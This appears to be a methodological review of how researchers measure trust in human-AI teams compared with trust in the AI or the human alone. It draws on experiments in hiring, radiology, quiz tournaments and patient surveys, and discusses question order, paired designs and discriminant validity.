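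Georganta and Ulfert (2024), in *My colleague is an AI! Trust differences between AI and human teammates*, asked 127 people to imagine working in a five-member publishing team whose data analyst was about to be replaced by either a human or an AI. The human and the AI had the same written profile. Participants rated the AI as less trustworthy than the human (3.75 against 4.02, p = .011) and reported less affective trust in it (3.58 against 4.02, p < .01), while cognitive trust was almost identical (4.24 and 4.28).

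All of these scores were meant to describe the new member, but the sample item for cognitive trust refers to the track records of "my team members". If participants saw that wording, some may have been rating the three colleagues who had not changed, which would help explain why the scores were so close. The wording can't be the full explanation, because the sample item for affective trust is also plural and those scores did differ. The researchers also dropped two items from the trustworthiness scale because they made it less consistent. One was about "team spirit" in the group and the other about a lack of confidence among colleagues, so both concerned the group more than the newcomer.

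### Rating a team from inside and outside

A patient or a surgeon can rate a doctor and a classifier as a team from the outside, but the doctor's own rating of the team includes her opinion of her own skill. If she is confident in herself, she may rate the team highly even if she has a low opinion of the classifier.

A doctor rating her team may also misunderstand what it includes. Cohen and colleagues point out that people who do not see an AI as a teammate may leave it out when they answer questions about their team. In a team of two, a doctor who does this is rating only herself. If she leaves herself out, as people often do when they judge a group they belong to, she is rating only the classifier. A researcher who sees an 8 out of 10 can't tell whether she rated herself, the classifier or, as intended, their joint readings.

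The researcher could tell her that "the team" includes the classifier, but Cohen and colleagues warn that this instruction may lead people to see the AI as more like a teammate, or more like a human, than they otherwise would. Repeating the question many times could make this worse. It may be safer to avoid the word "team" and ask, "How much do you trust the readings you make after seeing the classifier's marks?" The doctor could then answer the same question about the marks alone and about the readings she makes without them. Her self-confidence would still affect her first answer, but her third answer would give the researcher some idea of how much.

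An outside judge, such as the surgeon who gets the report, sees neither the classifier's marks nor the doctor's response to them, and so could not use a single report to tell the three doctors apart. If survey respondents are told only that "a doctor uses AI", one may picture the doctor who always confirms and another the doctor who overrules, so their ratings would be about different teams. Tielman and colleagues advise researchers always to describe the team's make-up. For decision support, the description should also cover who sees what, in which order, and who has the final say.

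Behaviour is also easier to observe in people outside the team. A surgeon can operate based on the team's report or ask for a second reading, and her choice is a sign of how far she trusts the team, though hospital rules and a full schedule will influence it too. The doctor in the team has no equivalent choice, because the team's decision is already her own. The closest equivalent is whether she asks a colleague to check it. Agreement and switch rates can't show how far she trusts the team, because they measure how she responds to the machine.

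### Whether distrust of one part spreads to the rest

Specialists in human factors, who study how people work with machines, have asked a similar question about systems with several automated parts. *Enhancing component specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez et al., 2022) applies it to cars. Suppose a driver's adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front, stops working properly. Her trust is component-specific if she loses trust only in the cruise control, and system-wide if she also loses trust in the automatic lane-keeping.

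The terms "system-wide trust" and "component-specific trust" go back to the psychologists David Keller and Stephen Rice, who wrote *System-wide versus component-specific trust using multiple aids* (2009). In an experiment they describe in *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, 36 people did a tracking task that simulated flying a drone while they watched two gauges. Each gauge had its own automated aid, and one aid was more reliable than the other. Participants tended to treat the two aids as a unit, so the errors of the worse aid counted against the better one. They may have been too busy with the tracking task to judge each aid separately. Lopez et al. (2022) still considered it unresolved whether people do the same with the systems in their own cars.

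Each gauge's aid works independently, so a fault in one is no reason to doubt the other. A doctor's final readings, however, depend partly on the classifier, so a patient who hears that it has become less accurate has good reason to trust those readings somewhat less. If the classifier's accuracy falls from 94% to 84%, and the doctor catches half of its errors and never overrules a correct reading, the team's accuracy falls from 97% to 92%. It would then be reasonable for the patient's trust in the team to fall about half as much as his trust in the classifier, and this should not be called system-wide trust. Doubting the readings the doctor makes without the classifier would be closer to doubting one gauge's aid because the other's had failed.

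Even that doubt can be reasonable, because a doctor, unlike an automated aid, can be responsible for the tools she works with. She may have chosen the classifier, or kept using it after its faults became obvious, and either would reflect on her judgement. Patients may also trust the software because they trust the doctor, if they assume that a good doctor would not work with bad software. Tielman and colleagues raise a similar possibility about managers, whose reputation may affect how employees see an AI system that they introduce.

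There is little direct evidence on whether distrust spreads from a machine to a person. In the teams of three, Georganta and Ulfert found no sign that an AI's presence lowered trust in the team by lowering the human members' trust in each other. But this was a weak test, because the supposed AI had not failed at anything and people hardly distrusted it.

The gauge experiments are a poor guide to the doctor's own trust because Keller and Rice's participants watched the aids from outside, whereas she is part of the team. If her trust were fully system-wide, a failing classifier would make her doubt her own judgment. It seems at least as likely that she would blame the classifier and trust herself more.

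The way people divide their trust also affects how to interpret a trust gap. A patient with system-wide trust gives the classifier, the doctor and the team much the same rating, whatever the team's record. A patient who thinks the doctor always confirms the classifier would also rate the team and the machine equally. Both patients could show a gap of zero, and researchers would need a separate rating of the doctor to begin to distinguish them.

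## Experiments that rated the team, the person and the machine separately

*Trust in hybrid human‐automated decision‐support* (Kares, König and colleagues, 2023) reports two online experiments in which some participants separately rated a human-machine team, the person in it and the system in it, using the same statements each time. Other participants rated a person or a system working alone, so the experiments could also test whether people see a machine differently when it has a human partner.

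### The shortlist and its source

In the first experiment, 170 participants imagined that they managed human resources at a company with 103 applicants for a job. They received a shortlist of 12, with each applicant's photo, one strength, one weakness, a score for work references and years of experience. The researchers assigned these details at random, and everyone on the list met the job requirements.

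Each group was told that the list came from a different source: a human resources employee (59 participants), an automated system (62) or "a cooperation between a human resources employee and an automated system" (49). Some lists had six men and six women. Others were mostly male, which could suggest bias because the applicant pool was almost evenly split.

Participants accepted or rejected the list, gave their reasons, and then rated the source. The trust score was the average of their ratings of three statements, such as "I would completely trust" the source, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Participants whose list came from the team rated every statement three times, once about the cooperation, once about the employee and once about the system. They also rated the trustworthiness of all three, using statements about ability, benevolence, freedom from bias and transparency.

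The second experiment had 154 participants and the same design, but the list named employees who might receive a bonus of up to 10% of their salary. The person, system and team groups had 49, 55 and 50 members. Kares and colleagues expected people to prefer a system for this task, because clear rules seem to suit bonuses better than hiring. Participants trusted the person more than the system in both experiments.

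In both experiments, participants judged the team from outside, much like the surgeon who gets the radiology report. They saw the finished list but not the system's output or what the employee had done with it.

### Trust in the team and in its parts

The averages below follow from the regression results that Kares and colleagues report.

| List | Person alone | System alone | Person and system |
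|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants, balanced | 2.92 | 2.20 | 2.93 |
| Applicants, predominantly male | 2.46 | 1.94 | 2.52 |
| Bonuses, balanced | 3.35 | 2.80 | 3.45 |
| Bonuses, predominantly male | 2.80 | 2.38 | 3.06 |

Participants who rated the team reported more trust than those who rated the system alone, with d = 0.73 in the first experiment and d = 0.71 in the second (both p < .001). In both experiments, the difference was a little over 0.6 points on the five-point scale. Trust in the team did not differ significantly from trust in the person alone. Trust was low in all three conditions, though. In the first experiment, even the team averaged about 2.7, below the midpoint of the scale.

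Trust in the system and trust in the employee hardly depended on whether each worked alone or in a team. Trust in the system differed between the team group and the system-only group by d = 0.02 in the first experiment (p = .89) and d = 0.21 in the second (p = .28). For the employee, the differences were d = 0.13 and d = 0.09, also not significant.

Adding a human partner raised trust in the team as a whole but did not detectably raise trust in the machine. If the partner had made people think better of the machine, the system should have scored higher inside the team than alone. The results fit better with people keeping their low opinion of the machine while trusting what it and the employee produced together. They also count against the idea that the team group simply gave generous ratings, since generosity would have raised the system's score too.

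The article gives no average ratings for the team's parts, but the effect sizes allow a rough estimate of the gap between the team group's trust in the team and its trust in the system. One standard deviation was about 0.9 points. In the first experiment, the system's average inside the team must therefore have been very close to its average alone, so the gap between team and system was about 0.6 points. In the second, the system's two averages differed by about 0.2 points (d = 0.21), but the article does not report which was higher. The gap was about 0.5 points if the system scored higher inside the team than alone, and about 0.8 if it scored lower.

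Ratings of trustworthiness followed the same pattern less strongly. The team scored higher than the system alone (d = 0.46 and 0.49), and the system again scored much the same inside the team as alone (d = 0.08 and 0.03). With balanced lists in the first experiment, participants rated the system 0.52 points below the person on ability (p < .001) but 0.45 points above the person on freedom from bias, a difference that narrowly missed significance (p = .054). The team's scores fell between the two on both qualities, yet its trust score matched the person's. This suggests that participants did not simply average their trust in the person and the system, though the differences are too uncertain to support a firm conclusion.

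A mostly male list lowered trust by roughly half a point when it came from the person, and the drop was not significantly different for the system or the team. Kares and colleagues had thought people might judge a biased list from a team more harshly, since neither partner had caught the problem, or more leniently, since two partners seem less likely to be biased. They found neither effect, but with about 25 people for each combination of source and list, only a large effect would have shown up. Trust in the team remained about 0.6 or 0.7 points higher than trust in the system even when the team's list looked biased.

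### How much the null results can support

The inference depends on the researchers' failure to find a difference, but they could have missed one. With 62 people in one group and 49 in the other, the 95% confidence interval around d = 0.02 runs from about −0.35 to 0.40. Working with a person could therefore have raised trust in the system by 0.4 standard deviations, which is more than half of the team's advantage. In the second experiment, the interval around d = 0.21 extends to about 0.6.

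Each experiment had only slightly better than an even chance of detecting a true effect of 0.4. If there was an effect of that size, the chance that both experiments would miss it is about one in five. Kares and colleagues had planned for 191 participants in each experiment but fell short both times, mostly because many people did not finish. Better opinions of the machine are still unlikely to explain all of the team's advantage, especially since the system's ratings inside and outside the team were almost identical in the first experiment.

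The finding that people trusted the team as much as the person needs the same caution. For balanced lists, the confidence interval for the difference between team and person runs from −0.46 to 0.48 points in the first experiment and from −0.44 to 0.64 in the second. A difference of half a point would be important, because the team's advantage over the system was only about 0.6 points.

The main comparisons are also limited because they compare average ratings from different people, some of whom rated the team and others a system alone. The difference in averages does not show how many individuals trusted a team more than the machine in it. Members of the team group rated both the team and the machine, but the article reports no test that compares the two ratings within each person. A gap of 0.6 points could mean that nearly everyone rated the team slightly higher, or that a third of the group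 rated it two points higher and the rest saw no difference.

Asking about the cooperation, the employee and the system side by side may also have encouraged people to give different answers, because three versions of one statement suggest that the researchers expect a difference. There is some evidence against this for the system's score, which was about the same among people who rated only the system. The team's score can't be checked in the same way, because everyone who rated the team also rated its parts. Kares and colleagues randomised the order of the items, so a comparison limited to people who rated the cooperation first would help to check it.

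### Trust ratings and rejected lists

Participants did not reject fewer of the team's lists, as they should have if higher trust led to more reliance. In the first experiment, they rejected 36.7% of lists from the team, 38.7% from the system and 35.6% from the person. In the second, the rates were 30.0%, 21.9% and 26.5%, so the team had both the highest trust rating and the most rejections. None of these differences in rejection rate was significant. In the second experiment, 15 of 50 people rejected the team's list and 12 of 55 rejected the system's.

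A single yes-or-no answer is a crude measure and may have missed a modest effect of the source, but the answers did vary with the make-up of the list. According to the article's breakdown by group, participants rejected 45% of predominantly male lists and 31% of balanced ones in the first experiment, and 38% and 12% in the second. (The article's text gives different percentages.) Kares and colleagues report that the make-up of the list had no significant effect on rejections, but because of how they set up their regression, the figure they tested applies only to lists from the person alone. With all three sources combined, the difference in the second experiment is far too large to attribute to chance.

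Participants could therefore act on the 12 photos and profiles in the list and ignore who had made it. People who can inspect a result have less need to trust its source, but a patient who cannot read a scan is unable to check it this way. The weak link between ratings and behaviour also fits what Spillner and colleagues found.

### The people and the scenario

About two-thirds of the participants were psychology students (64% in the first experiment and 70% in the second). Some had relevant experience, but mostly as the people being assessed. Roughly 32 of the 170 had helped to select staff as an employer, and only three of the 154 had experience of awarding bonuses. No real jobs or bonuses were at stake, so participants had to imagine the consequences.

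Each participant also saw only one list and never learned how the people on it turned out, so the ratings reflect first impressions. Kares and colleagues did not tell participants about the system's record or how the employee and the system worked together, so different participants may have pictured different teams.

Participants were therefore rating something closer to the idea of cooperation than to any particular team. Kares and colleagues suggest that any human contribution, even simple monitoring, might be enough to raise trust to the level of trust in a person. To test this, researchers could describe different amounts of human involvement to different groups. If participants trusted the team just as much when the employee only approved the system's choices, they would be responding to the presence of a human rather than to what the human did.

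### When the raters decide with the machine

Unlike these participants, a doctor who reads scans with a classifier is part of the team she rates. Experiments that ask such users to rate both the machine's predictions and the decisions they make with it are hard to find, although researchers may have published some under other names.

Inconsistent vocabulary makes such experiments harder to find. For *Same Team Label, Different Evidence*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) read 86 papers on human-AI teaming and related topics in full. Team or collaboration terms appeared in 14 of the 27 papers about one person working with an AI and in 20 of the 23 about several people working as peers. Only 20 of the 86 specified who could see the AI's output. The papers were chosen to cover varied settings, so these shares do not describe the whole field. But because team terms are used for both kinds of study,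 a paper with "trust in human-AI teams" in its title may be about trust in the AI or trust among the human members.

*Who Should I Trust* (2023) comes close to the missing experiment. It tests ways to help users rely on either themselves or the AI, depending on which is more likely to be right about a given case. Users rated their trust in the AI and their confidence in the decision-making process separately, on seven-point scales. With two of the methods, users working with the AI made the right final decision 76.7% and 75.4% of the time, compared with 70% for the AI alone and 72.1% for people alone.

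However, subtracting one of these ratings from the other would not measure a trust gap, because confidence in a process is not the same as trust in its results. A user might feel confident because the screen made clear when to defer to the AI, but still doubt many of the decisions that followed. A user might also find the process confusing but think the decisions were sound.

In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), users separately rated their trust in the AI's predictions, its confidence scores and its overall capability, each on a seven-point scale. All three ratings are about the machine. A fourth rating, about the decisions users made with the AI's help, would have measured trust in the team on the same scale with very little extra effort.

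Other experiments collect ratings of the person and the machine but not of their joint performance. Users in *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (2022) rated their own performance and the AI's. These two ratings don't determine how much they trusted the team. A user who gives herself 6 and the AI 8 might give the pair 9 if she thinks she catches its mistakes, or 7 if she suspects that she mostly makes its good answers worse.

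In *Teammates Instead of Tools*, which is about people working with autonomous drones, operators rated their trust in the autonomous agents from 1 to 10. They rated the team from 1 to 5 on a single question: "How effective do you believe your team was in completing the mission?" Because the scales differ, answers of 7 out of 10 and 4 out of 5 don't show how far apart an operator's two judgments are. The team question is also about a completed mission. An operator could think the team did well because the mission was easy, and still be reluctant to depend on it next time.

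A team with more than one human also involves trust between the humans. In *Using fNIRS to Identify Transparency- and Reliability-Sensitive Markers of Trust*, Eloy, Doherty and colleagues (2022) studied 19 teams, each with two students and a software agent. The teams placed crime-prevention resources on a map of Denver, and each member had data on different types of crime. The agent's reliability and its explanations both affected the students' trust in it. When the researchers reduced the agent's communication, the students' trust in each other and the team's cohesion also fell. This suggests that a change in a machine can affect relations between people, though Georganta and Ulfert looked for this effect in their teams of three and did not find it. The Denver study is weaker evidence about trust in the team's decisions, since two people can get on badly and still place the resources well.

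Researchers can also compare the two kinds of trust by observing behaviour when the same people can choose between letting a machine act alone and using it as an adviser. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) observed such choices at two quiz tournaments with 23 experienced players and 16 AI agents. In one type of question, a moderator read out clues and any player, human or AI, could interrupt with an answer. A wrong interruption cost points and shut the whole team out of the question. Teams could mute an AI to stop it interrupting. In the other type, the humans agreed on a guess, saw two AI teammates' guesses and explanations, and then gave the final answer. A muted AI still offered guesses in this second type, so a team could stop it from answering alone but still use it as an adviser.

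Teams often muted their AIs, at rates that ranged from 30% to 100% depending on the theme of the round. In one match, an AI interrupted the description of "a large-headed man with a multi-colored top hat" to answer "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence. The correct answer was Christ, and the AI's team immediately asked to mute it. Eight of the nine teams scored more points by muting their AIs than they would have by leaving them active. But when humans had the final say, humans and AIs did better together than either did alone.

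This result suggests that players trusted the team's answers more than the machine's, but it may also reflect the different skills that the two types of question demand. Interrupting requires judging when there is enough information to answer, and 29.4% of the AIs' interruptions were wrong, compared with 20.0% of the humans'. A team might mute an AI because of its poor timing while fully trusting its knowledge. To isolate the difference between trust in the machine and trust in the team, the organisers would have had to offer both options on the same question, with the same penalty for a wrong answer.

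*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* comes nearer to such a comparison. In paid forecasting tasks, participants chose between their own forecasts and those of an imperfect algorithm. They were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, and they performed better as a result. Their own forecasts were the alternative in both cases, so the difference reflects how they regarded the algorithm's forecasts with and without their adjustments. It does not necessarily reflect trust, because someone who liked having control would make the same choice even if she did not expect her adjustments to improve the forecasts.

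## How to tell whether two trust ratings measure two things

When people rate their trust in a team and then in its machine, the two averages will almost certainly differ. This may be because people hold one attitude towards the team and another towards the machine. But they may also have understood the two questions differently, or let their first answer influence their second. Or they may have a single attitude and rate anything that involves a person half a point higher.

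### The same question about two objects

The safest pair of questions uses the same statement twice and changes only its object, as Kares and colleagues did with the cooperation, the employee and the system. If a hospital asked patients about "your diagnosis" and then about "AI", some would think of chatbots when answering the second question. The hospital could instead ask about "the doctor's final readings of these scans" and "the classifier's marks on these scans", which match more closely.

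The same statement can mean different things depending on what is being rated. One statement about ability was that the source "can process all the necessary data required for the preselection". For an automated system, this is mostly about capacity. Almost any system can get through 103 applications, so a participant could agree strongly and still not trust its shortlist. For an employee, the statement is about time and patience. When rating the cooperation between the two, some participants may have thought it enough that the system could process the data, while others expected the employee to read everything too.

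The transparency ratings in the first experiment raise the same doubt. Participants rated statements such as "I think I could understand the decision-making processes of" the source. With balanced lists, the employee working alone averaged 3.35 and the system working alone 3.38, although the researchers had not explained how either chose. Perhaps participants imagined asking the employee for reasons and looking up the system's rules. Those are different kinds of understanding, so the similar scores don't show that participants found the two equally transparent in the same sense.

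A single questionnaire statement can hide a real trust gap between the team and the machine. For example, if the team scores 0.5 points higher on each of two statements, but the machine scores 0.8 points higher on a third because software reads faster than doctors, the average gap is only 0.07 points. Researchers can catch this by checking the gap on each statement before averaging. With a large enough sample, they can also test for measurement invariance, which means that each statement reflects the underlying attitude in the same way for the team and the machine.

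### Which question comes first

The classifier is part of the team, so the two trust questions are about a part and a whole. Survey researchers have long known that the order of such questions affects the answers. *Contrast effects and subtraction in part-whole questions* describes a telephone experiment with 913 adults in Oregon and 786 in Idaho, in which answers about the state's economy changed when the question followed a similar one about the local economy.

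The order of the questions can widen or narrow the gap between the two trust ratings. According to *Assimilation and contrast effects in part-whole question sequences*, a specific question brings to mind information that people then use in a general judgement, unless they see the two questions as belonging together. A patient who has just rated the classifier, and remembered that it mistakes blood vessels for tumours, may therefore give the team a lower rating too, which would narrow the gap.

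Strack and colleagues explain that the carry-over weakens when people treat both questions as part of one conversation, because they try not to repeat themselves and so leave out of the general answer what they covered in the specific one. After rating the classifier, the patient may take the question about the team to be about everything else, which is mostly the doctor. If she trusts the doctor more than the classifier, the gap between her two ratings will grow, but her "team" rating will be a rating of the doctor.

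A question about the doctor can also affect the machine rating. Schwarz and Bless (2007) argue that information can shift a judgement towards itself when people use it to form their picture of the thing they are judging, and away from itself when they use it as the standard of comparison. A patient who has just thought about an excellent doctor may use her as the standard and rate the classifier lower, without having learned anything new about it.

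Researchers can check for these effects by asking half the raters about the team first and the other half about the machine first. If the gap appears only when the machine comes first, subtraction is a likely cause. Researchers can also ask people to rate the team "taking both the doctor and the classifier into account". This wording makes subtraction less likely, though it may strengthen the carry-over.

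### One group of raters or two

In this invented example, sixty people rate both a team and its machine from 1 to 5. The team averages 3.4 and the machine 2.9. Both sets of ratings have a standard deviation of 0.9, and the correlation between them is 0.6.

Because each person gave both ratings, the researcher can calculate a gap for each of the 60 people. The standard deviation of these gaps is √(0.9² + 0.9² − 2 × 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.9), or about 0.80. Dividing it by √60 gives a standard error of about 0.10. The average gap is 0.5, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.29 to 0.71.

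If the ratings had come from two separate groups of 60, the standard error would be √(0.9²/60 + 0.9²/60), or about 0.16, and the interval would run from 0.17 to 0.83. The paired comparison is more precise because some people rate everything high and others rate everything low, and subtracting one of a person's ratings from the other largely cancels out these habits. To match that precision with separate groups, the researcher would need about 150 people in each, or 300 in total instead of 60.

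One person's gap is measured much less precisely than the average gap. Suppose each rating has a reliability of 0.8, so 80% of the variation in scores reflects real differences between people and the rest is noise. Subtracting one rating from the other removes much of the real variation, because the two ratings share it, but none of the noise. With a correlation of 0.6 between the ratings, the reliability of the individual gaps is (0.8 − 0.6)/(1 − 0.6) = 0.5, so half of the variation in them is noise. The researcher could be confident that this group trusts the team more on average, but not that a particular patient with a gap of one point does.

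Asking one person both questions also has drawbacks. The order can affect the answers, and people who see both questions may assume the answers should differ. Using separate groups avoids these problems, but each group may judge by a different standard. People who see only the machine question may compare the classifier with other software, while those who see only the team question may compare the team with other hospitals, so a 3 from one group may not mean the same as a 3 from the other.

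A good compromise is to ask everyone both questions in random order, and also to analyse the first answers alone as a comparison between two groups. But 60 people are too few for this. Each group would have only 30 people, and the gap between their first answers would have a standard error of about 0.23. The difference between the gaps in the two orders would have a standard error of about 0.21, so the researcher would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of order only if it changed the gap by nearly 0.6 points, which is more than the gap itself.

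### How strongly the two ratings correlate

Team and machine ratings can differ by an average of 0.5 points and still reflect a single attitude. If everyone rated the team exactly half a point above the machine, the gap would be certain, but each person's team rating could be calculated from their machine rating. Methodologists discuss this problem as discriminant validity. In *An Updated Guideline for Assessing Discriminant Validity*, Rönkkö and Cho (2022) say that two measures have discriminant validity if the correlation between them, corrected for measurement error, is low enough to regard them as measuring distinct things.

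The correction is needed because noise makes the correlation between two ratings weaker than the correlation between the attitudes they measure. The standard formula, which Charles Spearman published in 1904, divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. In the example, this gives 0.6/√(0.8 × 0.8) = 0.75.

A corrected correlation of 1 would be the clearest sign of a single attitude, since the two ratings would then put people in exactly the same order. Researchers disagree about how far below 1 the correlation must be to indicate two attitudes. Pieters, Baumgartner and Pieters (2025), in *Improving the Discriminant Validation of Multi-Item Scales*, list proposed cutoffs from 0.70 to 0.95 and call them arbitrary. They prefer to check whether the correlation is below the square root of each scale's reliability, because a scale should have more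 in common with what it is meant to measure than with something else. In the example, that limit is √0.8, or 0.89, so a correlation of 0.75 is low enough to treat the ratings as measuring two things.

Rönkkö and Cho sort correlations into bands by the upper end of the 95% confidence interval, instead of using one cutoff. They see no evidence of a problem if the upper end is below 0.8, a marginal problem from 0.8 to 0.9, a moderate one from 0.9 to 1, and a severe one at 1 or above. Using the upper end makes a large difference in small samples. With 60 raters, the interval around a correlation of 0.75 runs from roughly 0.51 to 0.93, even if the researcher knows the reliabilities exactly, so the result counts as a moderate problem. Bringing the upper end below 0.9 would take about 90 raters, and bringing it below 0.8 would take about 900.

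The corrected figure can also be too high. Someone who thinks hardly anything deserves complete trust will give low ratings to both the team and the machine on "I would completely trust". Such shared responses to the wording raise the observed correlation, and the correction then magnifies the increase. Pieters and colleagues recommend a confirmatory factor analysis, which estimates the measurement error and the correlation together and shows whether the model fits. When both ratings use the same statements, the model should also allow each statement's measurement errors to correlate across the two ratings. Researchers cannot estimate the reliability of a rating based on one statement asked once.

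Published figures are of little help. Kares and colleagues collected the data needed to correlate trust in the team with trust in its system, but their article does not report the correlation. Among the pairs of designers Georganta and Ulfert studied, trust in the partner and trust in the team correlated at .82. If both scales had a reliability of .9, correcting for measurement error would raise the correlation to .91, which is high enough to doubt that the designers were rating two different things.

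Correlation alone can't show whether two ratings measure different things. Rönkkö and Cho point out that biological sex and gender identity may correlate above .99 in the population and are still different things. Conversely, two thermometers that measure the same temperature, one only above freezing and the other only below, would correlate at about .45. Trust ratings could also correlate very highly while measuring different things. If everyone rates the same doctor and the same classifier, the raters may differ mainly in how trusting they are, which would raise or lower both ratings together. This could happen even if the raters fully understood the difference between the machine and the team.

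### Changing the machine and the person separately

The strongest test is an experiment that varies the machine's accuracy and the person's skill independently. If people distinguish the machine from the team, their trust in the machine should depend only on the machine's accuracy, while their trust in the team should depend on both.

For example, a researcher could show each rater 100 scans with the classifier's label, the doctor's final reading and the biopsy result. The classifier is right on either 80 or 95 scans. The doctor never overrules a correct label, and she catches either 20% or 80% of the wrong ones. The table gives invented average ratings for two sets of raters, A and B, who rate the team identically but the machine differently.

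| Classifier correct | Errors the doctor catches | Team correct | Team rating, A and B | Machine rating, A | Machine rating, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 4 of 20 | 84 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| 80 | 16 of 20 | 96 | 3.5 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| 95 | 1 of 5 | 96 | 3.5 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| 95 | 4 of 5 | 99 | 3.8 | 3.4 | 3.3 |

Averaged over the four versions, both sets of raters give the team 3.4 and the machine 2.9, the same gap as in the earlier example. But only the A raters judge the machine separately from the team. Their machine rating depends on the classifier, not the doctor. The B raters form one overall impression and subtract half a point when asked about the machine.

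The two middle rows are the most useful because the team is right on 96 scans in both, while the classifier is right on 80 in the first and 95 in the second. The A raters trust the second classifier one point more, and the B raters see no difference.

Real raters may well behave like the B raters. *Using System-wide Trust Theory to Analyze Passenger Loss of Trust in Aircraft* reports that when the oxygen masks failed, airline passengers also lost trust in the plane's other automated devices, in most cases nearly as much as in the masks, although the devices were logically independent. Keller and Rice saw the same effect with their two gauges. These experiments involved several machines, however, and people may find it easier to separate their trust in a machine from their trust in a doctor.

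Other patterns would point to other mistakes. If the team rating responds only to the doctor's skill, raters have probably ignored the classifier. If it responds only to the classifier's accuracy, they may assume that the doctor confirms every label. A machine rating that falls when the doctor gets better suggests that raters are comparing the classifier with her, which they can do only if they see the two as separate. There is reason to expect some comparison, since *Knowing How Personnel Selection Algorithms Compare With Human Recruiters Influences Their Perceived Trustworthiness*, by Arnestad, Bigman and colleagues, links people's view of an algorithm to what they know about how it compares with humans.

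The design needs the biopsy results because, without them, a rater could reasonably treat a skilled doctor's agreement as evidence that the classifier was right. Trust in the machine would then rise with the doctor's skill even among people who separate the two perfectly. The researcher should also keep the classifier's labels the same when changing the doctor's skill.

The test is harder to run when the raters are the doctors, because a researcher can't assign them a level of skill. The researcher could instead give some of them the patient's medical history, which the classifier does not use. Those doctors should then catch more of the classifier's errors, while its labels stay the same.

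Testing the prediction that trust in the machine does not depend on the doctor's skill also requires a large sample. If 60 people each saw one of the four versions, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of her skill on the machine rating would extend about 0.46 points either side of the estimate. An estimate of zero would then be consistent with an effect almost as large as the trust gap. With 400 people, the margin would be about 0.18 points.

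### A behaviour and a benchmark for each rating

If the two ratings measure different attitudes, they should predict different behaviour. Trust in the machine should predict whether people follow its output, and trust in the team should predict whether they accept the team's decision. A researcher could test this by asking outside judges either to accept an answer or to pay for an independent reading, with the same stakes each time. The answer would be the classifier's label in some cases and the team's reading in others. The judges should not see the scans, because they might then ignore where the answer came from, as the participants who received shortlists seem to have done.

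The team rating should then better predict whether people accept the team's readings, and the machine rating should better predict whether they accept the classifier's labels. Pieters and colleagues regard such evidence as indirect and as a supplement to the corrected correlation.

Each rating also needs its own benchmark, since Tielman and colleagues treat the machine and the team as each having their own trustworthiness. A trust rating is calibrated if it matches the accuracy of the machine or team being rated. In the second row of the table, the team is right on 96 scans and its classifier on 80. A researcher who compared a patient's high trust in this team with the classifier's accuracy would mistake it for overtrust.

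A rating from 1 to 5 doesn't convert exactly to a percentage, so it helps to also ask how many scans out of 100 the classifier gets right and how many the team gets right. Someone who answers 60 and 95 for this team underestimates the machine by 20 scans and the team by only one. The trust ratings are still needed, because two people who both expect 95 correct readings may differ in how willing they are to depend on those readings.

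Researchers have sometimes skipped the second benchmark and treated users' trust in an AI as a sign of how well they would perform with it. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca et al., 2020) tested this assumption. Participants judged whether the meals in 24 pictures had a fat content above a given percentage. Sixty-five of them saw a simulated AI's recommendations. In one half of the task, the explanations listed the ingredients the AI had recognised, and in the other half, they showed four similar meals.

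Participants trusted the AI more when it listed ingredients than when it showed similar meals (3.68 against 3.44 on a five-point scale, p = .01). But they were worse at catching its errors with the ingredient lists, answering correctly 48% of the time when its recommendation was wrong, compared with 63% with the similar meals (p = .01). When the recommendation was right, accuracy was similar with both kinds of explanation. The researchers repeated the experiment and got the same main results.

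The trust ratings also depended on the task. In a separate experiment, participants used the explanations to predict the AI's decisions, and this time they trusted it more with the similar meals (3.55 against 3.40, p = .02). But trust and accuracy sometimes rose together. Compared with recommendations alone, explanations of either kind raised trust in the AI from 3.17 to 3.56 and the share of correct answers from 68% to 74%.

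Later experiments also gave mixed results. Spillner and colleagues found only a weak link between reported trust and reliance. In the experiment by Warmsley and colleagues, the classifier that people trusted more also led to better team results, though participants could see their team's score when they rated their trust. Ratings of trust in the team don't necessarily match performance better, since they were almost unrelated to it in both of Georganta and Ulfert's experiments with student teams. None of these researchers collected matched ratings of a machine and its team and compared each rating with the accuracy of the machine or team it described, so it remains unknown whether team trust follows team performance more closely than machine trust follows machine performance.

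## How patients and the public rate AI-supported human decisions

Suppose a patient rates her trust at 8 out of 10 for her doctor alone, 5 for the classifier alone, and 7 for the doctor using the classifier. A study comparing the team with the doctor would find that AI lowers trust by one point, while a study comparing the team with the classifier would find that adding a doctor raises trust by two. Both findings would be correct, but only the second comparison measures the trust gap. Researchers have made both comparisons with patients and the public, though many of their studies allow only one.

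### The team compared with the machine alone

In surveys, many more people say they would accept AI that assists a clinician than AI that works alone. Chen and Cui (2025), in *Impact of AI-Assisted Diagnosis on American Patients' Trust*, cite one in which 94% of patients would accept AI assistance in skin cancer screening, but only 41% would accept AI on its own. In another, 47.7% accepted AI-assisted neurosurgery and 17.7% accepted fully automated neurosurgery. However, acceptance does not imply trust. A patient might agree to AI assistance because she expects the surgeon to ignore it whenever it matters.

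University of Michigan researchers asked participants to choose repeatedly between two diagnostic visits that differed in six features, including how well the AI performed, whether a clinician was present and who oversaw the system. Healthcare Purchasing News' *Survey Finds Patients More Likely to Trust Medical AI* reports a total of 36,000 observations. According to the University of Michigan's *Patients willing to accept AI as long as doctor is nearby*, a clinician's presence raised the likelihood of choosing a visit by 18.4%, while better AI performance raised it by up to 32.5%. Many participants would presumably have given up the clinician for a sufficiently better AI. The experiment measured choices, which people can make for reasons other than trust, such as wanting someone to talk to.

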